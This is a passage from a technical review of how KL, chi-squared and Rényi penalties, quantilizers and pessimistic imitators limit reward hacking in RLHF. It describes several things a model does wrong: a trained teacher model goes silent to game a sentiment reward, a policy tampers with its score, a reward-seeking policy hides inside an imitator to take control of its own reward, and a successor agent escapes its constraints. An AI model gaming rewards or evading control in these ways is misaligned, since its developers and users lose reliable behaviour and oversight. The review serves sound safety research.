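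They find the same divide for a system that picks at random among outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose true utility follows a standard normal distribution and the errors have the 1/x² tail. The selected outputs then have an average utility of about 0.2 when the threshold is 10, and about 0.002 when it is 1,000. Nearly every output that passes the higher threshold does so because of its error. A quantilizer with a very small q would gain almost nothing here, although its cap on harm would still hold.

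Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose true utility again follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy is exact for very good and very bad answers. For middling answers, with utility between −1 and 1, it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility, but the very highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers, because only they can be overrated. Selecting harder and harder pushes average utility towards 1 and no further. (Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, give the limit as 0.)

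Gao and colleagues found overoptimisation in a setting where there should have been none if reward models are light-tailed and their errors independent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that outputs with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike, and that this kind of dependence explains the result. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, though the open reward models they tested did not. They conclude that, in either case, the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does. Korbak and colleagues argued nearly the opposite.

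### Tests for heavy tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a somewhat heavier tail than a normal distribution. Since Llama is a far more realistic base model than a random generator, the evidence favours light tails.

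Random samples reveal little about the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, but its probability under Llama was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.01 × (ln 0.01 + 1,339.7), or 13.35 nats, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.026. A quantilizer with the same divergence would draw every answer from the top two in a million of Llama's answers, ranked by reward.

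These results are reassuring about ordinary use, but the search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. The results also concern reward models trained on human preferences, and other rewards can be naturally heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose reward is its profit, since financial returns are known to have heavy tails.

A developer can always clip the reward to a range of width R. The density ratio under π\* is then at most exp(R/β), which is about 150 when R is five times β. Game-playing systems have long used a similar fix, clipping each change in an Atari score to between −1 and 1. Clipping suits a proxy whose extreme values are mistakes, but a trading agent with clipped rewards would get the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one if both fell below the clipping range.

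### A one-in-a-million action under three limits

Suppose people take some harmful action once in a million decisions, so its base probability p is 0.000001, and the proxy gives it the highest score. How often could an optimised system take it?

Best-of-6 can choose that action only if it appears among the six samples, which has a probability of at most 6p, or six in a million. The KL divergence of best-of-6 is ln 6 − 5/6, or 0.96 nats.

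The chi-squared divergence (χ²) is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the base model's outputs. If the action's probability rises from p to s, the cheapest way to make room is to scale everything else down evenly, and the divergence is then

χ² = (s − p)² / (p(1 − p))

Setting this to 1 gives s = p + √(p(1 − p)), which is very nearly √p, or one in a thousand.

For a KL budget of 1 nat, the same even scaling gives the equation

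s × ln(s/p) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − p)) = 1

It has no neat solution, but s = 0.095 makes the first term 1.09 and the second −0.09. The system could take the action in 9.5% of its decisions, or 95,000 times as often as people do. Repeating the calculations for even rarer actions gives these maximum probabilities:

| Limit | People: 1 in a million | People: 1 in a billion | People: 1 in a trillion |
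|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-6 | 6 in a million | 6 in a billion | 6 in a trillion |
| χ² divergence of 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in a million |
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |

A KL budget gives little more protection against an action that people take once in a trillion decisions than against one they take once in a million, because the KL divergence needed to make an action common depends only on the logarithm of its original probability. To keep the action as rare as best-of-6 would, a developer would need a KL budget close to zero, which would also rule out nearly all useful change.

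Setting both budgets to 1 is arbitrary, but that choice doesn't explain the gap. Best-of-6 has a χ² divergence of 36/11 − 1, or 2.27. If each budget were just large enough to permit best-of-6, the policy could take the one-in-a-million action 0.15% of the time under χ² and 9.2% of the time under KL.

These are worst cases. Under a KL penalty, the action reaches 9.5% only if it outscores everything else by about 11.6β, because its odds must rise by a factor of about 105,000, whose natural logarithm is 11.6. A proxy with modest errors never gives the action that large an advantage. With the 1/x² tail, an error can be any size. Because best-of-6 caps density ratios, it raises the average error only from 2 to 4.4, while a KL budget of 1 nat allows the average to rise without limit.

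### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that KL penalties are too weak and propose χ² penalties instead. (Their χ² is half the one defined above.) Their main reason is that χ² measures how well a reward model's accuracy on the base model's outputs carries over to another policy's outputs. If the root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is ε, the mean absolute error on the new policy's outputs is at most ε × √(1 + χ²).

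For example, suppose the base model produces a certain set of outputs 0.25% of the time, and a reward model overrates those outputs by 1 point but is right about all others. The reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's outputs is then 0.05. If optimisation moves the model to a χ² divergence of 1 from the base model, the average error is at most 0.07. At a KL divergence of 1 nat, the model could produce the overrated outputs 26% of the time, for an average error of 0.26.

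The best policy under a pure χ² penalty has the same form as the pessimistic alternative to best-of-n described earlier, so outputs that score below a cut-off get zero probability. This is a problem for DPO, whose derivation requires every output to have some probability. Huang and colleagues therefore combine the χ² and KL penalties in χPO, which changes one line of DPO's code to replace the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. For a ratio of 1,000, this raises the term from 6.9 to 1,006.9.

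If true rewards lie between 0 and R, the largest density ratio under the combined penalty is around 1 + R/β, ignoring constants. Under KL alone, it can reach about exp(R/β). When R is ten times β, these are about 11 and 22,000. The two methods aren't equally strict at the same β, and a smaller β lets χPO move further. But as β falls, the largest ratio grows more slowly under χPO than under KL alone, which gives a developer more control.

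Huang and colleagues prove that χPO learns a policy nearly as good as any given alternative, using a number of comparisons proportional to that alternative's average density ratio. Earlier work showed that the number of comparisons DPO needs depends on the worst-covered policy the model could learn, so a single badly covered policy can make that number very large.

The guarantee's error bound grows exponentially with the range of the true reward, though Huang and colleagues say this is unavoidable under the standard model of how people choose between two answers. They also prove that no method can give the same kind of guarantee for all kinds of preferences. The best β depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, and Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose it from data.

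A χ² penalty does not fully solve the heavy-tail problem either. The gain in average reward is at most σ√χ², where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base model, but with the 1/x² tail σ is infinite and this limit disappears. Clipping the errors makes σ finite, and σ grows very slowly as the clipping point rises. With errors clipped at one million, a χ² budget of 1 would allow the average error to rise by at most 5, while a KL budget of 1 nat would allow a rise of more than 40,000.

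### Penalising the states a system visits

For a system that acts over many steps, the penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. Developers usually compare the probabilities of actions in each state. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead penalises differences in the occupancy measure, which is how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

Suppose an assistant looks after a server for 1,000 steps. On the first step it switches off the activity log, which people do once in a million steps, and afterwards it does exactly what people would do with the log off. The first action has a KL divergence of 13.8 nats, which averages to 0.014 nats per step. If the log stays off once switched off, people spend about 0.05% of their time in that state, while the assistant spends nearly all of its time there. The χ² divergence between these shares of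 time, called occupancy measures, is about 2,000. Kosoy's quantilal control also compares occupancy measures, but it limits the largest ratio between them instead of their χ² divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the proxy has a known correlation with the true reward, ρ, across the states and actions of the base policy. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy earns. Measure both rewards in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The proxy is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times an uncorrelated error with a standard deviation of 1. By the σ√χ² limit, optimisation can shift that error's average by at most √χ², which gives

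gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)) / ρ

With a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain below 0.6 does not guarantee any true gain. A follow-up paper, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), gives the matching penalty strength as σ√(1 − ρ²), where σ is the proxy's standard deviation, so a less reliable proxy needs a stronger penalty.

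Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in several simulated environments with proxy rewards prone to hacking. Penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward than penalties on actions in every environment. In some environments, the researchers found it hard to set an action penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement on the base policy.

Nobody can compute occupancy exactly in a large environment, so the method trains an extra network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimates the divergence from its output. The accuracy of the penalty therefore depends on the accuracy of that estimate. A developer also has to know the correlation, which requires some measurements of true reward. Kwa and colleagues point out that their heavy-tail result applies equally to KL divergence between occupancy measures, so changing what the penalty compares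 isn't enough by itself.

### Other divergences and other corrections

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study a family that includes all three limits in the last table. The Rényi divergence of order α is

log(average of ratio^α over the base model's outputs) / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. It equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and becomes the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α approaches infinity. A developer can therefore limit rare outputs more strictly by choosing a larger α. A limit of 0.69 at order 2, equivalent to a χ² divergence of 1, allows the one-in-a-million action about once in a thousand decisions. The same limit at order 4 allows it about once in 19,000.

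Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any order above 1, a fixed budget limits the gain in proxy reward if the tail falls like exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which includes some heavy tails. Their proof doesn't cover the 1/x² tail, which is heavier, but Hölder's inequality shows that a fixed budget still limits the gain there for orders above 2.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and checking the results with a stronger one. Since ordinary reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts, they made the tails heavy by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. This keeps the ranking of answers the same but makes extreme scores enormous. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, they generally rose and levelled off. But β was 1 in every run,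 and Rényi divergence never decreases as the order rises, so the higher orders also penalised more strongly, and a larger β might have helped the KL runs too.

In a second experiment, without artificial tails, Zhang and colleagues used an attack that searches for token sequences that a reward model overrates, even if the text is nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the attacked model's scores developed a heavier upper tail, and an independent reward model's scores rose and then fell. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, the independent scores levelled off instead. Kwa and colleagues found light tails on ordinary text, but those tails may therefore become heavier once a model is optimised against the reward.

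Theory does not yet identify a best divergence. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, analyse a broad class of penalties for training that keeps collecting new preferences. They prove that the total shortfall grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, for both KL and the mixture of KL and χ². The choice of penalty affects only a constant. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the candidates the system considers, so it does not cover a reward model that can never be right about some outputs.

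Instead of changing the divergence, a developer can correct the reward. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, start from a reward model that gives a range of possible scores for each answer, and replace them with a single cautious score:

cautious score = −β log(average of exp(−score/β))

If three reward models give an answer 10, 1 and 1, the plain average is 4, but at β = 1 the cautious score is 1.4. An answer that gets 3 from all three still scores 3, so it ranks higher. A very large β gives a score close to the plain average, and a very small one gives a score close to the lowest of the three. The correction works on an isolated error of any size, but not on an error that all the models share.

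*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with gradient regularisation, which penalises large training gradients and so steers the model towards parameters where small changes to them have little effect on the reward. With each method tuned separately, gradient regularisation usually did better than a KL penalty, especially when the reward model was weak. With the strongest reward model, a KL penalty whose reference model was periodically reset worked slightly better. But gradient regularisation doesn't limit density ratios, so a model that scores well on average could still take a one-in-a-million action far more often than people do.

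## KL budgets when the human distribution is only estimated

The calculations in the previous section assumed that the base model reproduces the human distribution exactly. A real imitator only estimates that distribution, so a KL budget keeps the optimised model close to the estimate, which may differ from what people do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025), Cohen and colleagues argue that this difference matters most in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator has little evidence about what people would do and a policy optimised for reward can exploit the imitator's uncertainty.

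### Closeness in the wrong direction

KL divergence is an average over the outputs of the first of its two distributions, so their order matters. Training on human demonstrations minimises KL(human‖imitator), which averages over what people do. A KL penalty limits KL(optimised‖imitator), which averages over what the optimised model does. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, part of an online course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, attributes the difference to the source of the samples, which supervised training draws from the data and reinforcement learning draws from the model itself. For safety, a developer needs KL(optimised‖human) to be small, but the other two can both be small while this one is infinite.

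Cohen and colleagues prove this with a two-outcome example. Suppose people always give a safe reply, and the imitator gives a harmful one 1% of the time. KL(human‖imitator) is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator scores as very close to people. If a model copies the imitator exactly, KL(model‖imitator) is zero, but KL(model‖human) is infinite because the model sometimes gives a reply that people never give.

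Optimisation can then increase the error. The table shows how often a model with a KL budget of 1 nat could give the harmful reply.

| Imitator's probability of the harmful reply | KL(human‖imitator), nats | Highest rate after optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | 16% |
| 1 in a million | 0.000001 | 9.5% |

Making the imitator 10,000 times more accurate on this reply cuts the highest possible rate of harm only by a factor of about four. Best-of-n and quantilizers also start from the faulty estimate, but they can multiply the probability it gives this reply by at most a fixed factor.

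More data does help in a situation that keeps recurring. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of something that has not happened in N trials as 1/(N + 2). After a million safe replies, an imitator that followed this rule would assign the harmful reply a probability of about one in a million, and a policy that always gave that reply would need a KL budget of 13.8 nats. Each tenfold increase in the data adds 2.3 nats. The rule offers no such protection in a situation that has never come up.

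### A reward-seeking policy inside the imitator

The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator based on Solomonoff induction, a prediction method that covers every computable way of continuing a sequence. Each candidate is a program, and a program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. The weights then shift towards programs that predict the data well. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, trusted people choose the first actions in one long history, and the optimised policy chooses the later ones.

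Let E be some kind of event that has never happened in that history, such as an action that will probably send an email to the White House. The proof has five steps:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, and afterwards it predicts whatever actions would earn close to the maximum reward.
2. The variant is longer by at most Δ bits. They cover a description of E, a description of the reward function, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a fixed amount of code for the search. Its starting weight is therefore at least 2^−Δ times the original's.
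3. Before E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No data can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. Every program has such a variant. When E first happens, the variants together hold at least 2^−Δ of the imitator's total weight.
5. The imitator therefore gives any course of action at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The density ratio never exceeds 2^Δ, so the KL divergence is at most Δ × ln 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

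(The paper's statement of the theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid limit if its logarithms are natural ones.)

The policy incurs this KL divergence only once, however long it acts afterwards. It can also delay the divergence by copying the imitator until E happens, which uses none of the budget. Since a policy with near-maximal reward fits within the budget, the best policy within the budget must earn at least as much reward.

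The limit doesn't depend on who the demonstrators were. Even if they would never behave this way after E, an imitator that has not seen them in that situation cannot rule it out, and it is especially slow to rule out behaviour that a short program can describe.

Cohen and colleagues need separate assumptions to conclude that high reward is dangerous. They consider an agent that could earn the maximum reward for ever by taking control of its own reward and stopping people from interfering. They assume that only unsafe strategies like this one earn near-maximal reward permanently, and that the agent is capable enough to find them. If an honest strategy could earn nearly as much, the theorem would still hold but would be much less alarming.

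The size of Δ also matters. An extra 40 bits would require at most 28 more nats, but 40 bits is only five characters of text, and the code has to include a search through possible plans. Cohen and colleagues call the fixed part small but give no number. If everything fitted into 1,000 bits (125 characters), it could require up to 693 nats. If a developer allowed less than that in total, the proof would not establish failure. However, the budget covers the agent's entire remaining life, and a policy that averaged only 0.001 nats per action would use up 693 nats in 693,000 actions.

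### Why more data helps so little

The amount of human data does not appear in the limit. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that the next new one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest unprecedented event in the past month of an adult's life with the simplest one in a baby's second month. They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

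The proof can use reaching a particular time step as its new event, because some very large numbers have very short descriptions. There is a power of two between any number and its double, so the agent would never have to wait longer than its history so far to reach one. To describe 2^m, one only has to describe m. A history of a million steps is close to 2^20, and a history of a trillion steps is close to 2^40. Going from the first to the second means describing a number near 40 instead of one near 20, which takes one or two more bits. A million times as much data would therefore raise the safe budget by about one nat.

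Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. This supports the claim that new situations keep arising, but it is weaker evidence that a neural network in such a situation would assign noticeable probability to a switch to reward-seeking.

The theorem assumes an imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, and this is its weakest connection to current systems. No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a trained network doesn't hold a weighted list of all programs. Cohen and colleagues cite an argument by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that neural networks generalise well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. They regard Solomonoff induction as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and take its failure as a warning about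 imitators that improve in that direction. The theorem also concerns a single unbroken history, so it fits a long-running agent with a lasting memory better than a chat assistant, which usually starts each conversation afresh.

### Total variation distance is worse

One might hope that a different measure of distance would avoid the problem. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit on it, Cohen and colleagues prove, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise expected reward, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of people. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and an assistant has three possible actions:

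| Action | Proxy reward | People | Best policy within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give an ordinary answer | 0.4 | 70% | 65% |
| Give a very good answer | 0.6 | 30% | 30% |
| Tamper with the score | 1.0 | 0 | 5% |

The very good answer gains no probability, and the model now tampers with the score one time in 20, although people never do. A KL limit relative to a perfect imitator of people would forbid tampering and shift probability towards the very good answer. KL divergence fails here only when the imitator is imperfect, so Cohen and colleagues kept KL divergence and looked for a better imitator.

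### The silent teacher

To test part of the argument, they trained a language model to play a teacher in conversation with a student. They started from Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral AI, and used the same base model to generate the student's replies. After each student reply, the teacher received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive the reply sounded to a small classifier. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. Positive replies are a plausible sign of a good conversation with an ordinary teacher, but few people would want a teacher to pursue nothing else.

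The researchers first tried the usual fixed KL penalty and struggled to tune it. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also prevented any learning. One older remedy is to adjust the penalty during training. The 2019 controller described in the RLHF Book lecture raised the penalty coefficient when the measured divergence was above a target and lowered it when the divergence was below. The training library open-instruct now uses a fixed coefficient of 0.05.

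Cohen and colleagues built a hard limit on KL divergence into the policy instead. At each token, the network outputs the fraction of its remaining budget to use. The program then mixes the network's probabilities with the base model's in the proportion that gives that divergence. The budget was 10 or 20 nats per episode, and the researchers raised it gradually from zero over the first half of training. For comparison, the best-of-n formula gives 10 nats for about 60,000 samples and 20 nats for about 1.3 billion.

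With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, which earned 0.5 points. A delighted reply could earn twice as much, but it used more of the episode's tokens. If a real exchange took 50 tokens, five would fit into an episode and earn at most 5 points, while 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens each would earn 16. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies.

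Most of the KL divergence came from the beginning of the conversation. Under the base model, a teacher is very unlikely to ignore the student's first few remarks, but after several silent exchanges, more silence is likely, so continuing the pattern added almost no KL divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the change in spacing or for guaranteeing empty replies, but the policy used nearly all of it to produce the same pattern, with partial success.

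GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat policies | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

The margins of error are about 2 to 5 percentage points, which corresponds to roughly 300 pairs per comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo was a weak judge by later standards, and the paper reports no human ratings for comparison. Its judgements are believable here because the fault is obvious in the transcripts, where a teacher says nothing in response to a student's friendly remarks.

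The small number of training runs is a bigger limitation. There were three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and the researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward. Discarding it is reasonable for studying how a successful optimiser behaves, but it means a developer cannot use the results to estimate how often training will find the exploit. The margins of error also cover only the choice of transcripts, not the variation between runs.

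The experiment also compares only distances of 0, 10 and 20 nats from the base model. True utility, as far as the judge measured it, was already lower at 10 nats than at 0, so a higher score stopped meaning a better conversation somewhere below 10 nats. A budget of one or two nats might have made the teacher more encouraging without silencing it.

### Closer to the model than to people

The experiment was meant to show a policy that stays close to the imitator and moves far from people. The researchers could not measure the second distance, because nobody knows the probabilities of the process that produced Mixtral's training text, so they argue from plausibility. They think fewer than one in 22,000 human conversations written down for training would show a teacher repeatedly saying nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they conclude that the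 policy is probably more than 10 nats away from people.

This argument is most convincing for a policy that misbehaves nearly every time, so it is less secure for the 10-nat teacher, which was only partly silent. If every one of the teacher's episodes had shown the silent pattern, the base model would have to give that pattern a probability of at least one in 22,000. If half of them did, the base probability could be as low as about one in two billion, and it is harder to be sure that human text contains the pattern less often than that.

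Cohen and colleagues state which steps of their argument they tested. Their experiment shows that an optimiser can steer an imitator into a simple pattern with a modest, one-off increase in KL divergence. It doesn't show that policies with near-maximal reward are simple because a short program can search for them, since silence is simple for other reasons. The teacher also began its strategy at once rather than waiting for an unprecedented event. They say the base model and the training were both too weak to produce the failure the theorem describes.

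### Total divergence and divergence per token

The KL divergence is incurred only once, so dividing it by the length of the text is misleading. The researchers tested this by retraining the agents on 512-token episodes with the same total KL budgets.

| Total budget | Episode length | Budget per token | Empty teacher replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nats | 256 tokens | 0.039 nats | Many |
| 10 nats | 512 tokens | 0.020 nats | About as frequent |
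| 20 nats | 256 tokens | 0.078 nats | More frequent than at 10 nats |
| 20 nats | 512 tokens | 0.039 nats | More frequent still |

Divergence per token did not measure how strange the teacher's behaviour was. By that measure, longer episodes should have looked more normal, but the share of empty replies stayed level or rose, because more of the transcript came after the switch. The teacher behaved quite differently in the first and last rows, even though both allow the same divergence per token.

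A limit per token also becomes looser as the task gets longer. At 0.039 nats per token, a 100,000-token task would have a total budget of 3,900 nats. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *how load bearing is kl divergence from a known good base* suspects that the KL term mostly works at the level of sentences, keeping the text natural but doing little to restrain a model's long-term plans. The model could then write fluent paragraphs that lead up to an exploit of the reward. The comment gives no measurements, but the arithmetic is consistent with it. If the imitator would follow a plan once in 1,000 attempts, a model that follows it every time adds 6.9 nats of divergence, which is less than 0.001 nats per token over 10,000 tokens. A developer who watches only the average per token would be unlikely to notice such a change.

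### An imitator that asks for help

The remedy that Cohen and colleagues propose is to change the imitator. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages its models of the demonstrator, so an action keeps some probability if any one model allows it. The pessimistic imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* uses the lowest probability instead and asks the demonstrator for help with the remainder. Suppose it has three models of a server administrator, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%:

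| Action | Model A (60%) | Model B (30%) | Model C (10%) | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart the server | 70% | 60% | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Wait | 30% | 40% | 40% | 34% | 30% |
| Wipe the disk | 0 | 0 | 10% | 1% | 0 |
| Ask for help | – | – | – | – | 20% |

Wiping the disk has a probability of 1% under the average, and an optimiser with a KL budget of 1 nat could raise that to 36%. Its probability is zero under the minimum, so any policy that ever wipes the disk has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

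The imitator ranks models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues prove that if α is below δ times the starting weight of the true model, the true model always remains plausible with probability at least 1 − δ. If the true model started with a weight of one in a million and the developer wanted 99% confidence, α would have to be below one in 100 million.

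Using the pessimistic imitator changes the slogan from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do". The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any model on the list assigns to it. As long as the true model is on the list, this minimum cannot exceed the true human probability. Every density ratio is then at least as large against the imitator as against people, and so is the KL divergence. A policy within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of people, which solves the direction problem.

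The guarantee is no stronger than a KL budget measured against actual human behaviour. Such a budget rules out actions that people never take, but optimisation could still make a very rare human action common, as the previous section showed.

### The price of asking

When the models disagree, pessimism makes the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 100%, so a policy that always acts uses some of the KL budget even if it does nothing unusual. In the server example, the probabilities of the three actions add up to 80%, so such a policy has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats, from the imitator. A thousand decisions like this one would use at least 223 nats. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the optimised policy decline to act and hand the decision to a person. They suggest giving unfinished tasks a utility of zero so that the policy acts whenever the budget permits.

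The imitator asks for help less often as it gains experience. The cube of its probability of asking, summed over all time steps, is finite. A probability that falls as 1/√t would satisfy this condition and lead to about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and 20,000 in the first 100 million.

But the proven limit on that sum is extremely loose, because it grows with the inverse cube of α. The simulated travel agent described at the start had about half a million possible models of the demonstrator, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. If the models began with equal weights, the limit would be about 10⁵⁰, which is useless as a forecast, since the imitator made only a few hundred requests. In one decision partway through, the plausible models gave one set of restaurant preferences probabilities between 11% and 44%. The imitator cautiously used the lowest of these, 11%, while the demonstrator's real probability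 was 22%.

Both results assume that the true demonstrator is one of the models, which is realistic in a toy world but not for a person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this and say they can offer no general advice on choosing α. For language models, nobody knows how to compute the list of plausible models. A developer could train several imitators and take the minimum over them, but the 2025 paper expresses reluctance to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the set covers every relevant possibility. Imitators trained on similar text may all be wrong in the same way about a new situation.

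Even a perfect pessimistic imitator would be limited in what it could achieve. Cohen and colleagues aim for performance that is decently superhuman and not catastrophic, and they say their paper has no roadmap to anything better. People can often recognise a good result that they could never have produced, such as a winning chess move, so a reward may remain a useful guide where human behaviour no longer is. A pessimistic imitator gives up that guidance to obtain its guarantee.

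### Combining several models

The nearest practical relative of the minimum rule is a method that Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, designed for a group of models of which some may be unsafe. The developer doesn't need to know which ones, only to assume that at least s of them are safe. The method works as follows:

1. Pick one of the models at random and draw an output from it.
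2. Ask every model for the probability of that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all of them, and accept the output with that probability.
4. If the output is rejected, try again, and give no answer after R attempts.

With three models and s = 2, an output with probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4% has an 83% chance of acceptance. An output with probabilities of 0.01%, 0.01% and 10% has only a 0.3% chance, because one model gives it a much higher probability than the others do. The rule would therefore catch a model that hides a secret message in an ordinary-looking picture, which inspecting the picture alone could not reveal. With s = 1, the rule uses the lowest probability, as the pessimistic imitator does, but a single hostile model could then block every answer.

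Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the s safest models. Unlike the pessimistic imitator, their method needs only samples and probabilities, which language models can supply. But two good language models may give very different probabilities to the same long answer, which makes acceptance less likely. Ten attempts all fail 11% of the time if each draw has a 20% chance of acceptance on average, and 90% of the time if the chance is 1%. Their experiments used artificial distributions and image generation, and they mostly leave increasing the overlap between models to future work. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), records acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and uses them to exclude models that seem unsafe for a given task.

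Neither method optimises anything, so neither can yet replace the base model in reinforcement learning. They show that agreement between models can be used in place of a known human distribution when the models overlap enough, but the resulting system again sometimes gives no answer.

### Pessimism about reward

Another approach changes the reward instead of the imitator. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes a reward model to be pessimistic, then trains a language model against it with and without a KL penalty. The policy had a win rate of 36.0% at a KL divergence of 11.6 with the penalty, and 40.8% at a divergence of 114.0 without it. With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made the policy much worse. A large distance from the base model is therefore not harmful in itself if the reward remains reliable as the policy moves away, although a win rate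 is weak evidence about rare disasters.

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) make the agent pessimistic about future reward. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has much more to lose than to gain from trying anything new. Whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor (a person or another policy) takes over. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of getting −L forever is enough to trigger this.

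Here, a simple new event leaves the agent unable to rule out a switch to terrible rewards, so control passes to the mentor. The same mathematics helped the reward-seeking policy in the earlier theorem, where such an event left the imitator unable to rule out a switch to strange behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if L is large enough, the optimising policy never causes an event of a given complexity before a mentor has caused it. The required L doubles with each extra bit of complexity.

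The agent doesn't need to stay close to the mentors the rest of the time, and it eventually performs at least about as well as the best of them at almost every step. It also hands over control at random, less and less often, to learn what they know. The share of steps that the mentors control shrinks towards zero. However, the proven limit on safety takeovers grows in proportion to L, so protecting against more complicated events may require more supervision.

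Like the ideal imitator, this agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. The agent also cannot tell good novelty from bad, so it could not be the first to achieve an easily described result beyond its mentors. It might also build a successor without its constraints, and a mentor who took over the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

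## Search guided by human play: Go and Diplomacy

Game-playing programs that combine an imitator with search can discover strategies that no person has tried. In Go, this took DeepMind's AlphaGo far from human play and helped it win. In the board game Diplomacy, where players need allies, a program trained without human games did badly among people. Programs penalised for departing from human play did much better.

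### How search found Move 37

Google DeepMind describes AlphaGo as combining search with two neural networks, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that predicted the winner. AlphaGo first learned from thousands of expert human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. On 10 March 2016 it won its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Google, 2016) reports that several of AlphaGo's moves surprised expert commentators.

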